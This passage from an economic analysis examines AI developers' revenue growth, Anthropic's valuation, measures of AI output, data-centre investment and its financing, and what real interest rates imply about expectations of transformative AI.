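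That crossing would be useful evidence because the developers could not reach it by taking money only from other software vendors. Some would have to come from elsewhere, such as wage budgets, consumers or advertisers, and customers' payrolls would again show whether it came from wages.

You and Bye call the six-year calculation a way to understand the current growth rate, not a reasonable forecast. The calculation doesn't show why customers would keep trebling their spending. If a bakery chain with $1 billion in sales grew by 15 per cent a year, its sales would exceed the size of today's world economy in 83 years, but it would run out of customers first. AI developers could likewise run out of work that their models do well, or of chips to run them on.

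The comparison also mixes two kinds of total, because world output leaves out sales from one business to another, such as the miller's flour in the earlier example, while the developers' revenue includes many of them. Revenue of $110 trillion would therefore not mean that AI developers produced everything in the world. It would still require an enormous change in the economy, because customers would have to earn enough to pay them.

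The calculation implies that either growth falls well below threefold a year within about six years, or AI will have reshaped the economy. The bakery's growth must also end eventually, but it could continue for decades without being very informative. Each further year of threefold growth in AI removes a sizeable part of the range in which AI could still be an ordinary industry.

The AI developers' revenue could become very large even if its growth slows sharply. You and Bye describe a typical path to maturity, in which revenue triples in one year, doubles in the next, then grows by 50 per cent and finally by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Starting from $105 billion, revenue would reach $315 billion after one year, $630 billion after two and $945 billion after three. If it then grew by 25 per cent a year, it would reach almost $1.5 trillion after five years in total. That would be comparable to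 all of today's business software spending, but only a little over 1 per cent of world output.

### New abilities or a maturing market

The case for continued growth is that each step in AI's abilities creates a new market. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT and the model GPT-4 raised its run rate to $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. A second burst of growth followed in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for programmers to hand them whole tasks. Sales from any one step normally follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. If a new curve starts before the last one flattens, total revenue can keep rising steeply. Agents that complete large projects, or do office work other than programming, could start the next curve.

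Anthropic's accounts offer some support for this. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, according to Sacra, compared with 129 per cent at Snowflake. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the year to the third quarter. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from existing customers who greatly increased their use, whereas ordinary adoption would depend more on new customers who each spent about as much as the old ones. But a bank that gave Claude to 50 programmers in 2025 and to 5,000 in 2026 would also count as an existing customer spending far more, even though that growth is adoption and would end once every programmer had access.

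The opposing argument is that AI could earn a great deal from a few kinds of work, such as programming, before those markets fill up. Suppose the world has 30 million programmers who each cost their employers $50,000 a year, or $1.5 trillion in total. Coding tools that earned a tenth of that would bring in $150 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate in late 2026. The developers could therefore have achieved all their growth so far even if AI were not much use to nurses, builders or judges.

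Large customers still spend little on AI relative to their other costs. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that these payments were less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses in the third quarter. Optimists see plenty of room for growth in that figure. Anthropic's revenue from these companies could also increase tenfold and still be less than 1 per cent of their spending.

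A breakdown of revenue by type of work would help to settle the argument. If revenue from programming levelled off while insurance claims, contracts and medical paperwork became the main source of growth, the theory of successive steps would look much stronger. If total growth faded as the programming market became saturated, AI would look more like a very successful software product. The third quarter's slowdown fits the second pattern, but it could also be a brief pause between two steps, and one or two quarters of data aren't enough to distinguish them.

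### What Anthropic's valuation assumes

Investors have bet heavily on continued growth. They valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, $965 billion in May 2026 and about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. By 4 December the shares were trading 45 per cent above the offer price, which valued the company at about $2.2 trillion.

Much of the increase in Anthropic's valuation reflects higher sales. The May valuation was about 21 times the company's revenue run rate, and the November valuation was about 19 times the estimated run rate of $80 billion. The ratio then rose to about 27 as the share price increased.

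If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and receive no dividends, a company worth $2.2 trillion has to be worth about $3.5 trillion in five years. If the market then values it at 25 times its yearly profit, that profit has to be about $140 billion. If its profit margin is 30 per cent, it needs yearly revenue of about $470 billion, almost six times the October run rate.

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 43 per cent a year, which is fast but far slower than tripling every year. If it tripled every year, it would reach $470 billion in less than two years. An investor could therefore buy the shares expecting Anthropic to become one of the world's largest technology companies, without expecting transformative change. The price could also reflect a small chance of a much larger outcome and a larger chance of disappointing results.

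Selling below cost doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's rapid sales growth. Running its models for customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion. Computing and infrastructure for research and future models cost another $9.7 billion. In the third quarter, total operating expenses exceeded revenue by $567 million, partly because Anthropic had to buy expensive computing power at short notice and partly because of donations. It is still uncertain whether customers will pay enough to cover the research too. OpenAI is much further from covering its research costs, with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter.

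### Two companies with 89 per cent of start-up revenue

MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups tracked by The Information. The start-ups' combined run rate was nearly $80 billion, and the two leaders' share had risen by 4.5 percentage points in six months. Those figures imply that the leaders' revenue grew by more than 120 per cent in that time, while the other 32 companies' revenue grew by about 50 per cent.

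The percentage depends on which companies are in the group. The group excludes public companies such as Google, which sells its own models, and Microsoft, which has earned at least $6 billion from its Copilot products. The two leaders' share of Exponential View's revenue estimate for the whole generative AI industry was only a little over half. Their revenue also includes payments from other AI companies. When a programmer pays for a coding app that runs on Claude, the app's owner records the sale and then pays Anthropic, so part of the payment appears in both companies' revenue. Exponential View removes this double counting from its total.

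Carollo and colleagues attribute a noticeable share of American software output to the AI developers, but their estimate has a similar problem. It measures gross output, which includes sales to other businesses. If Salesforce buys $20 worth of access to an AI model and uses it in a product that sells for $100, gross output rises by $120, although customers receive only $100 worth of software. The developers are still very small relative to the whole economy. Even if every customer were American, revenue of $130 billion would equal about 0.4 per cent of US GDP.

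Concentration among AI developers does not distinguish the two paths, because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, whether it ends up as office software or replaces most office workers. Carollo and colleagues find that a handful of firms dominate development in the United States, and that fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who use AI use open-source models. However, open models' share of use has recently risen a lot on services that let programmers switch easily between models.

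A less concentrated market is also consistent with either path. The investment firm Sequoia expects AI models to become interchangeable over time, with most of the profit going to companies that build applications on them. If so, the developers could end up like electricity suppliers, which earn modest profits from something every factory needs. The developers' share of AI revenue would then fall even if AI were transforming production. A high and rising share would mainly show that the leading models are hard to replace, which affects who profits from AI but is weak evidence of how far it will spread.

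### An island that exports answers

Revenue can understate how much AI is producing, because prices fall as the models improve. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tries to measure output directly with a statistic it calls AI GDP. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute but wrote the paper in his other roles. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

They imagine that all the data centres and AI laboratories in the United States stand on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour, and it exports answers, computer code and other AI output to the rest of the economy. It also trains new models, which count as investment because they will produce output in later years. Its GDP is what it makes minus what it imports:

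AI GDP = training + AI services − data-centre labour − electricity − AI services labour

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Imported labour and electricity | −4.2 | −10.6 | −23.2 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

Chips and data centres come from outside the island, so they are added to the total as investment and subtracted as imports, which leaves it unchanged.

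Korinek and McKelvey estimate the dollar amounts from the electricity that AI data centres use rather than from sales. They work out how many hours of chip time that electricity could power and multiply by the hourly rental price. They assume that half of this computing power goes into training and research and half into running models for users. They then value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them.

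The resulting $164 billion for 2025 is more than five times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year. Other companies account for some of the difference, as does free use, which the method counts as if someone had paid for it. But the gap is too large to treat AI GDP as the amount customers were willing to pay.

### From 144 per cent to over 2,000 per cent

Spending on AI computing power grew by about 144 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. Korinek and McKelvey's quality-adjusted measure of AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. Almost all of the difference comes from their price index for AI services.

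The index groups AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and tracks the lowest price in each group for processing a million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A new top group enters the index only in the month after it appears, so its arrival doesn't distort the result. The price for a given level of ability fell by about 97 per cent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer the same questions. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as many answers of the same quality (35 divided by 2.2), which means the cost of each answer fell by about 94 per cent a year.

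The growth in output then follows in three steps:

1. Spending on running models grew about 2.4-fold a year, and each dollar bought 16 times as much. Output for users therefore grew about 39-fold, or by roughly 3,800 per cent.
2. The computing power used for training grew about 3.1-fold, and better methods made each unit about 2.8 times as effective. Training output grew almost ninefold, or by nearly 800 per cent.
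3. Since each activity has half of the computing power, the average growth rate is about 2,300 per cent.

The equal split is a weak assumption, because companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. If only a quarter of it went into running models for users, average growth would fall to about 1,500 per cent, which would still be extraordinary.

To illustrate the adjustment, suppose a translation agency pays an AI service $1 a page to translate 100 pages in the first year. A year later it pays about 6 cents a page and spends $243 on almost 3,900 pages. Its spending has risen by 143 per cent and its output by about 3,800 per cent. At the first year's price, those pages would be worth almost $3,900. But the agency would never have paid that much, and many of the extra pages may be documents that few people wanted to read.

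The same problem affects the national figures. In 2023 prices, AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the whole US economy produces. The $31 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, which is more than anyone could have paid, so it doesn't show that the economy doubled in size.

This growth barely shows up in official GDP. Businesses buy most AI services to make something else, and GDP counts only the final product, just as it counts a loaf of bread but not the flour in it. Prices also fall nearly as fast as output grows, so the value of sales rises much less than output. Computer chips followed the same pattern: their output grew enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed small and fairly steady. Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier findings that the internet's benefits missing from official statistics were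 too small to explain weak productivity growth. They don't think AI is distorting the headline figures much yet, but they expect the distortion to grow if AI starts to replace labour instead of assisting it.

### Do better test scores mean more useful work?

The price index treats two models with the same benchmark score as equally useful, and counts a lower price for that score as a gain for customers. The Federal Reserve note on AI indicators warns that strong benchmark results do not necessarily mean a model can complete tasks at work. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge the same gap, and add that people often use a more powerful model than a simple job needs, or use AI where it helps very little.

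Benchmarks can overstate the economic value of AI for years and then understate it. For example, an insurer might use an AI model that gets 90 per cent of claims right. Since nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong, an employee checks them all. The next model gets 97 per cent right. It makes 70 per cent fewer mistakes, but the employee still has to check every claim, so the insurer saves hardly any more time. A later model gets 99.9 per cent right and the insurer stops checking. This last improvement looks small on a test but removes most of the remaining cost.

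The index falls by 94 per cent a year, which means that prices halve every three months. As a rough comparison, price cuts and discounts in Anthropic's third quarter reduced its revenue by only about 3 per cent. Both figures can be right if customers got much better answers for nearly the same money, or if the biggest price falls were for older abilities that Anthropic's customers no longer want. In either case, how much customers gained depends on what they did with the better answers, which test scores don't measure.

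The national accounts provide another check on the quality gains. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that these gains would have added 2 percentage points to US economic growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if they had passed fully into final products, which they present as an upper limit. Statisticians may struggle to measure the quality of AI answers, but they have much more experience measuring the output of the banks, shops and factories that use AI. Gains near that limit should have raised productivity in many industries that buy AI, yet output per hour grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024.

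The index could also understate AI's value, because people get a lot of use from free chatbots and many subscribers would probably pay more than they do. Benchmark scores leave out those benefits, and GDP largely does too. A better measure for businesses would be the full cost of a finished piece of work, such as a correctly settled claim, including the time people spend checking it.

Korinek and McKelvey suggest watching whether the price of a given level of AI ability stops falling while use keeps growing. AI developers now compete mainly with one another, so prices fall as rivals catch up. If AI could do most office jobs without supervision, customers would instead compare its price with an employee's wages and accept a much higher one. Prices might then stop falling, and the growth in AI output would start to appear in revenue and GDP. A chip shortage could also stop prices falling, so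 the sign would be convincing only if customers were also producing more with fewer staff.

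## Data-centre investment

AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which are spending several times the developers' revenue on new data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings, servers and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion.

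Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add Oracle and compare the total with the US economy:

| Year | Capital spending of five companies ($ billion) | Equivalent share of US GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4 |

The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate from June. In October, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

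These percentages overstate investment in the United States, because the companies also build abroad. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of their spending is there. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that the totals increasingly miss data centres that the companies lease from other owners.

National statistics avoid both problems. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) finds that US investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. This total includes laptops and office networks that businesses would have bought anyway. Investment above the 2015–2022 trend, which is a better measure of the AI boom, was 1.3 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

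### Railways, highways and fibre-optic cable

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects AI investment to be larger relative to the economy than any of the great American infrastructure booms. The figures for the earlier booms come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft:

| Boom | Period | Average investment (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 |
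| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 |
| Telecoms and fibre-optic cable | 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6 |

The last row is a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending, while the other rows show what companies and governments built. The March draft put the AI figure at 2.8 per cent, but it relied on announced and planned projects, some of which companies may never build.

Actual investment in 2026 is close to the railway average and well above the telecoms boom, which peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP. Railway investment had reached 2.6 per cent in 1854, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. The ranking changes if we compare how much investment rose during each boom. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) calculates that spending on data centres and chip factories had risen by about 1 per cent of GDP by mid-2025,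 half the rise in information technology (IT) investment in the 1990s. Even Furman's figure of 1.3 per cent for late 2026 is below the 1990s rise.

Earlier booms often ended badly for investors, even when the technology was useful. Ahamed (2026), a historian of the 1870s railway boom, is "genuinely frightened" by the comparison. Aldasoro and colleagues find that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after past investment booms, with the largest slowdown after the dot-com boom. They also find little evidence that such booms raised growth in the following five years.

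A failed AI boom would probably leave less usable infrastructure than a failed railway or fibre-optic network. Tracks and cables last for decades, so new owners could buy them cheaply from bankrupt companies and keep using them. About two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is IT equipment, mostly chips that last only a few years. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value than the chips.

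### Why an imported server adds nothing to GDP

Investment on this scale should be obvious in GDP, but most of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and then subtract the part that went on foreign products:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP stays the same. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, rose from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. If companies installed all of them, the accounts would change like this:

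| $ billion a year | Through 2023 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in these computers | 50 | 450 | +400 |
| Subtracted as net imports | −50 | −450 | −400 |
| Direct effect on GDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra $400 billion in purchases alone has raised investment by about 1.2 per cent of US GDP, without directly adding anything to GDP. The gain comes later, if the servers help people produce more. Construction adds to GDP directly, because American builders and electricians do most of the work.

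Furman assumes that 75 per cent of the extra AI investment is imported: about 90 per cent of computers, 80 per cent of communications equipment and 10 per cent of construction. The extra investment equals 1.3 per cent of GDP, so about one percentage point goes abroad. He calculates, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. The White House says AI-related investment increased GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, but its calculation does not seem to subtract imports.

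Di Giovanni (2026) finds in *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* that the import surge has not made the overall trade deficit much larger either. According to Furman, the deficit in AI equipment has risen sharply while the rest of the deficit has shrunk.

The rise in share prices during the AI boom has helped the economy about as much as the construction, because richer shareholders spend more. When Furman includes this effect, the boom's contribution doubles to 0.6 per cent of GDP. In his model, if both the investment and the share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point the year after, which is far from a recession. A real crash could do more damage than this, because the model is built largely on the assumption that a bust is a boom in reverse.

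So modest GDP growth during the boom does not show whether AI is succeeding or failing, and strong growth would not have either.

### What companies would have to believe

Investment records what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter try to work out what those expectations are by asking how much more productive the AI sector must have become for the spending to break even. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to productivity. A quarter of the capital wears out each year, so over the four years from 2024 to 2027 companies have to expand their stock of equipment and keep replacing it:

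total spending = starting capital × (1.75 × productivity multiple − 0.75)

The five companies started with about $620 billion of capital and are expected to spend $2,452 billion. The productivity multiple is therefore about 2.7.

Making the AI sector 2.7 times as productive adds only about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030, because the sector produced only about 3 per cent of output before the boom. Wachter and Wachter also consider one or two further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030. With two further jumps, the extra growth reaches 58 percentage points. Investment up to 2027 is the same in every case, so the spending so far fits both a useful new industry and an economic transformation. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of each further jump because that represents the greatest uncertainty, so those odds do not come from the investment data.

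The companies may also be wrong about the first jump. Telecoms companies in the late 1990s laid far more cable than their customers needed. A race between rivals can have the same result. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve half the market, their total capacity will be two and a half times what the market needs, even though each plan looked reasonable by itself. Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation assuming that each company expected to be the only survivor. The required productivity multiple still ranged from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, so a race alone does not explain the spending.

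A later fall in investment would also be hard to interpret, because companies that have as much equipment as they want only need to replace what wears out. In Wachter and Wachter's model, replacement costs about $440 billion a year after 2030 if no further jump occurs, well below the 2026 level, even though the original investment was sound. Replacement costs about $1.2 trillion a year with one further jump and about $3.2 trillion with two. Spending that stayed above $1 trillion for years would therefore be more informative than another record in 2027.

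### Paying for chips before they wear out

Revenue is a better test of whether the companies' expectations were right. To recover the price of a machine over *n* years and earn a yearly return *r*, its owner needs:

yearly income = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose cloud companies spend $750 billion in a year, two thirds of it on IT equipment and one third on buildings and power. If they want a 10 per cent return, and the equipment lasts four years and the buildings last 20, they need to earn about $158 billion a year on the equipment and $29 billion on the buildings, or $187 billion in total. If the equipment lasts six years instead, the total falls to $144 billion.

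On the four-year assumption, covering the five companies' spending for 2025, 2026 and 2027 would require about $555 billion of revenue a year. The generative AI industry's annual revenue run rate was close to $200 billion in August 2026. If electricity, staff and other costs took half of all revenue, the industry would need about $1.1 trillion a year, between five and six times its August level. It would reach that in about two years if it grew 2.3-fold a year, the two leading developers' pace since August.

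The revenue actually needed is lower, because some of the equipment supports search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But even $1.1 trillion would be about 1 per cent of world output, so data centres could pay for themselves without transformative change. If revenue growth stalled, many of the chips would wear out before they had earned back their price.

While data-centre chips are new, company profits are a poor guide to how long the chips will stay useful, because profits depend on the company's own estimate of that lifespan. Google says its servers and networking equipment generally stay useful for six years, so each year it records a sixth of their price as a cost. If they last only four years, the yearly cost should be a quarter of the price, and Google is recording a third too little. The rent that owners can charge for three-year-old chips would be a more direct guide.

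Demand for computing power is strong for now. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the year to the third quarter and that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. Data centres are therefore unlikely to sit idle in 2026. However, some of the customers are AI developers that pay for computing power with investors' money, including money from the companies that sell them the computing power. Sales to banks, shops and hospitals would be stronger evidence that the computing power is producing something of value.

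### From cash flow to debt

Cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending at the five companies to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

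Some forms of borrowing hardly appear in the borrowers' accounts. Meta sold 80 per cent of its Hyperion data-centre project to the investment firm Blue Owl. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90 per cent of the project's cost. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under a series of four-year leases and can leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the site goes up for sale, and Meta has to make up any shortfall below a guaranteed price.

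Under American accounting rules, neither the future rent nor the guarantee yet counts as debt on Meta's balance sheet. The joint venture pays at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would pay on its own bonds, or about $270 million more a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites an estimate by the credit rating agency Moody's that the large cloud companies have $970 billion in lease commitments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets.

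Because of the guarantee, Hyperion's lenders are relying on Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. Their willingness to lend is therefore weak evidence that they expect AI to be profitable. Loans to a data-centre owner without such a guarantee would be stronger evidence, since repayment would depend on demand for its computing power.

Investment funds have also lent more than $200 billion directly to AI-related companies. Aldasoro and colleagues find that these borrowers pay almost the same interest margin as other companies (6.2 percentage points compared with 6.1). They think this conflicts with the companies' very high share prices, and suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risks or shareholders are overestimating future profits. But the margins and share prices could both be reasonable, because shareholders benefit from a small chance of enormous profits,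 while lenders receive the same interest however well the company does.

When companies borrow more to build data centres, disappointing returns become more dangerous because lenders and pension savers share the losses. But the borrowing is weak evidence of whether AI is transforming the economy or only adding to software markets, since companies borrow for good projects as well as bad ones.

### Who else is investing

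If AI were reorganising the economy, investment should spread from the companies that sell it to those that use it. Aldasoro and colleagues find that spending by businesses that used IT drove almost all of the computer boom of the 1990s, while the companies that produce IT are driving the current boom.

The reorganisation and retraining behind the productivity J-curve would be part of that spread. Investment statistics omit most of this work, but there has probably been little of it so far, because most American firms barely use AI.

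Physical investment outside data centres is mostly falling. Furman finds that private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, spending on building factories fell by 22 per cent, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13 per cent each. Spending on power, which includes oil and gas, rose by 6 per cent, probably partly to supply data centres.

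The fall in factory building is evidence that AI has not yet transformed physical work. Companies would have to start building robot factories years before robots that could replace builders and cleaners became common. But some of the decline may reflect the completion of chip factories that government subsidies encouraged earlier in the decade. If investment in factories and robots rose while data-centre spending stayed high, that would be much harder to explain as a software boom.

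The AI boom may be holding back other investment. Furman notes that the economy was already near full employment with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so extra demand leads to higher interest rates, which discourage house building. The Richmond Fed also describes competition for people, citing research that found young AI scientists moving from leading universities to companies, where they produced less novel work.

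### Memory chips, phones and computers

AI data centres also compete with phone and computer makers for memory chips. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones, according to Soto and colleagues. They also dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so the economists use South Korean export prices as a guide to memory prices. New chip factories take years to build, so when AI companies order more memory, prices rise until other buyers buy less.

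Higher memory prices should affect cheap phones most. If a $150 phone contains $30 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60, doubling the price of memory adds 20 per cent to the cost of the cheap phone and 6 per cent to the cost of the expensive one.

Carollo and colleagues find that rising prices for memory chips, software and some other AI-related products have increased overall US inflation. In 2026, AI affects prices mainly through demand for the products needed to build and run it, though it could later lower inflation by making businesses more productive.

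Higher memory prices also inflate the investment figures. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and doubles in price, the server costs 20 per cent more but is no more powerful. Part of the record spending in 2026 therefore reflects higher prices, and the computing power that companies install is growing more slowly than their spending.

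## Real interest rates as a forecast of growth

Borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates. Rates can also rise if people expect AI to make everyone much richer soon, because they then have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore propose using real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) to forecast when AI will transform the economy. They consider both AI that causes explosive growth and AI that wipes out humanity.

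### Expecting to be rich, or dead

Suppose a nurse earns $50,000 a year and expects to earn $200,000 in ten years. An extra $1,000 is worth more to her now than it will be then, so she would rather borrow than save. If millions of people think like her, more of them want to borrow, fewer want to lend, and the real interest rate rises until borrowing and lending match. The rate also rises if people expect AI to kill everyone within ten years, because they would have no use for their savings. A high rate could therefore reflect either expectation.

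The standard formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is:

real interest rate = impatience + (smoothing factor × expected growth in spending per person)

Impatience is the return people would want even if they expected to be no richer. The smoothing factor measures how much they dislike uneven spending over time. Extinction risk works like extra impatience, so a 1 per cent risk each year adds about one point to the rate. With impatience of 1 per cent and a smoothing factor of one, the formula gives:

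| Expected growth | Real interest rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 15 per cent | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| 90 per cent chance of 2 per cent, 10 per cent chance of 15 per cent | 1 + 3.3 = 4.3 |

The last result is too high for an actual long-term bond, because it averages the growth rates and ignores how much people would need the money on each path. After ten years of 15 per cent growth, people would be four times as rich and would value the bond's payment much less. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on the slow path. With a smoothing factor of one, a dollar is worth 82 cents to people on the slow path, who have become 22 per cent richer, and 25 cents to people on the fast path. A 10 per cent chance of the fast path lowers the average from 82 to 76 cents. This raises the ten-year real rate by about 0.75 percentage points instead of 1.3, and the 30-year rate by about a third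 of a point.

The example also assumes that fast growth would start at once. If everyone were certain that growth would stay at 2 per cent for seven years and then jump to 15 per cent, the ten-year rate would be nearly 7 per cent.

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices because AI could move share prices in either direction. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and human extinction would make shares worthless.

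### Do growth and real rates move together?

Real interest rates are hard to measure because nobody can observe expected inflation directly. Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on these bonds came before faster GDP growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. But the data start in 1985 at the earliest, and the growth periods overlap heavily (the ten years from 2000 and the ten years from 2001 share nine years), so there are few independent observations.

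They therefore ran two further tests. Real rates rose when professional forecasters raised their estimates of long-term growth, and also after unexpected increases in valuable new patents, which should raise growth expectations without being caused by interest rates. They found similar results when they used inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds.

Several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Many used short-term rates, where the effect can run the other way, since a central bank that raises rates slows the economy for a year or two. The long-term evidence seems more relevant to AI. It gives some reason to expect a slightly higher rate when people expect slightly faster growth, but it comes from countries with ordinary growth, so it doesn't test the formula at 15 per cent growth.

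### Real yields at the end of 2026

The ten-year yield on the US government's inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, was 2.90 per cent on 4 December 2026, up from 1.85 per cent a year earlier, according to Federal Reserve data in Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026). In data going back to 2003, the yield has been higher only during the financial panic of late 2008 and on a few days in autumn 2026.

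| Maturity | 27 February 2026 (%) | End of April 2026 (%) | Latest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.35 (April) |
| 10 years | 1.72 | 1.94 | 2.90 (4 December) |
| 20 years | 2.19 | 2.45 | 2.48 (end of May) |
| 30 years | 2.43 | 2.71 | Above 3 (August) |

The figures up to May come from Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) and the same site's pages for the 5-year, 10-year and 20-year yields. The August figure is from 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). The 5-year and 20-year yields have probably risen since spring too.

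With impatience of 1 per cent and a smoothing factor of one, a real yield of 2.90 per cent corresponds to expected growth of 1.9 per cent a year, which is ordinary.

Longer bonds can show whether investors expect faster growth later. A 20-year yield is roughly the average of the rates for the first and second decades, so the April yields imply a rate of about 3.0 per cent for the second decade (2 × 2.45 − 1.94). The same method gives about 3.2 per cent for the third. The formula implies that investors expected growth of little more than 2 per cent a year even in the 2050s. They could still have believed in a small chance of explosive growth, because such a chance hardly affects long-term yields.

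The rise over the past year is more striking than the level. If the whole rise came from a new belief that growth might jump immediately to 15 per cent, investors would have had to raise the probability they gave this from zero to about 14 per cent. Other causes clearly contributed, so 14 per cent is an upper limit under this interpretation. Most of the rise came after the Stanford tracker's "mild" reading in July. The yield still averaged 2.18 per cent in June, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

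### Yields fall when better models appear

If a new AI model is good news about growth, real yields should rise when it comes out. Andrews and Farboodi tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and found that they fell. The latest version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, about six weeks each way. More than half of the releases came in 2025, often only weeks apart, so they used a regression to separate the overlapping effects.

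Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after an AI model's release. The fall typically began two or three weeks before the release, possibly because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. Changes as unusual as the real ones came up about 4 per cent of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13 per cent of the time with 30 days on each side. Both figures account for the number of bonds tested. The pooled result is therefore suggestive but not overwhelming.

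The evidence is stronger when encouraging releases are separated from disappointing ones, using forecasts on the site Metaculus of when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the encouraging releases, and random dates matched that result less than 1 per cent of the time in the shorter window.

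Other events could also have affected yields around the releases. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But yields still fell around encouraging releases when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, although some of those results were no longer statistically significant. Controlling for economic news made little difference at long maturities.

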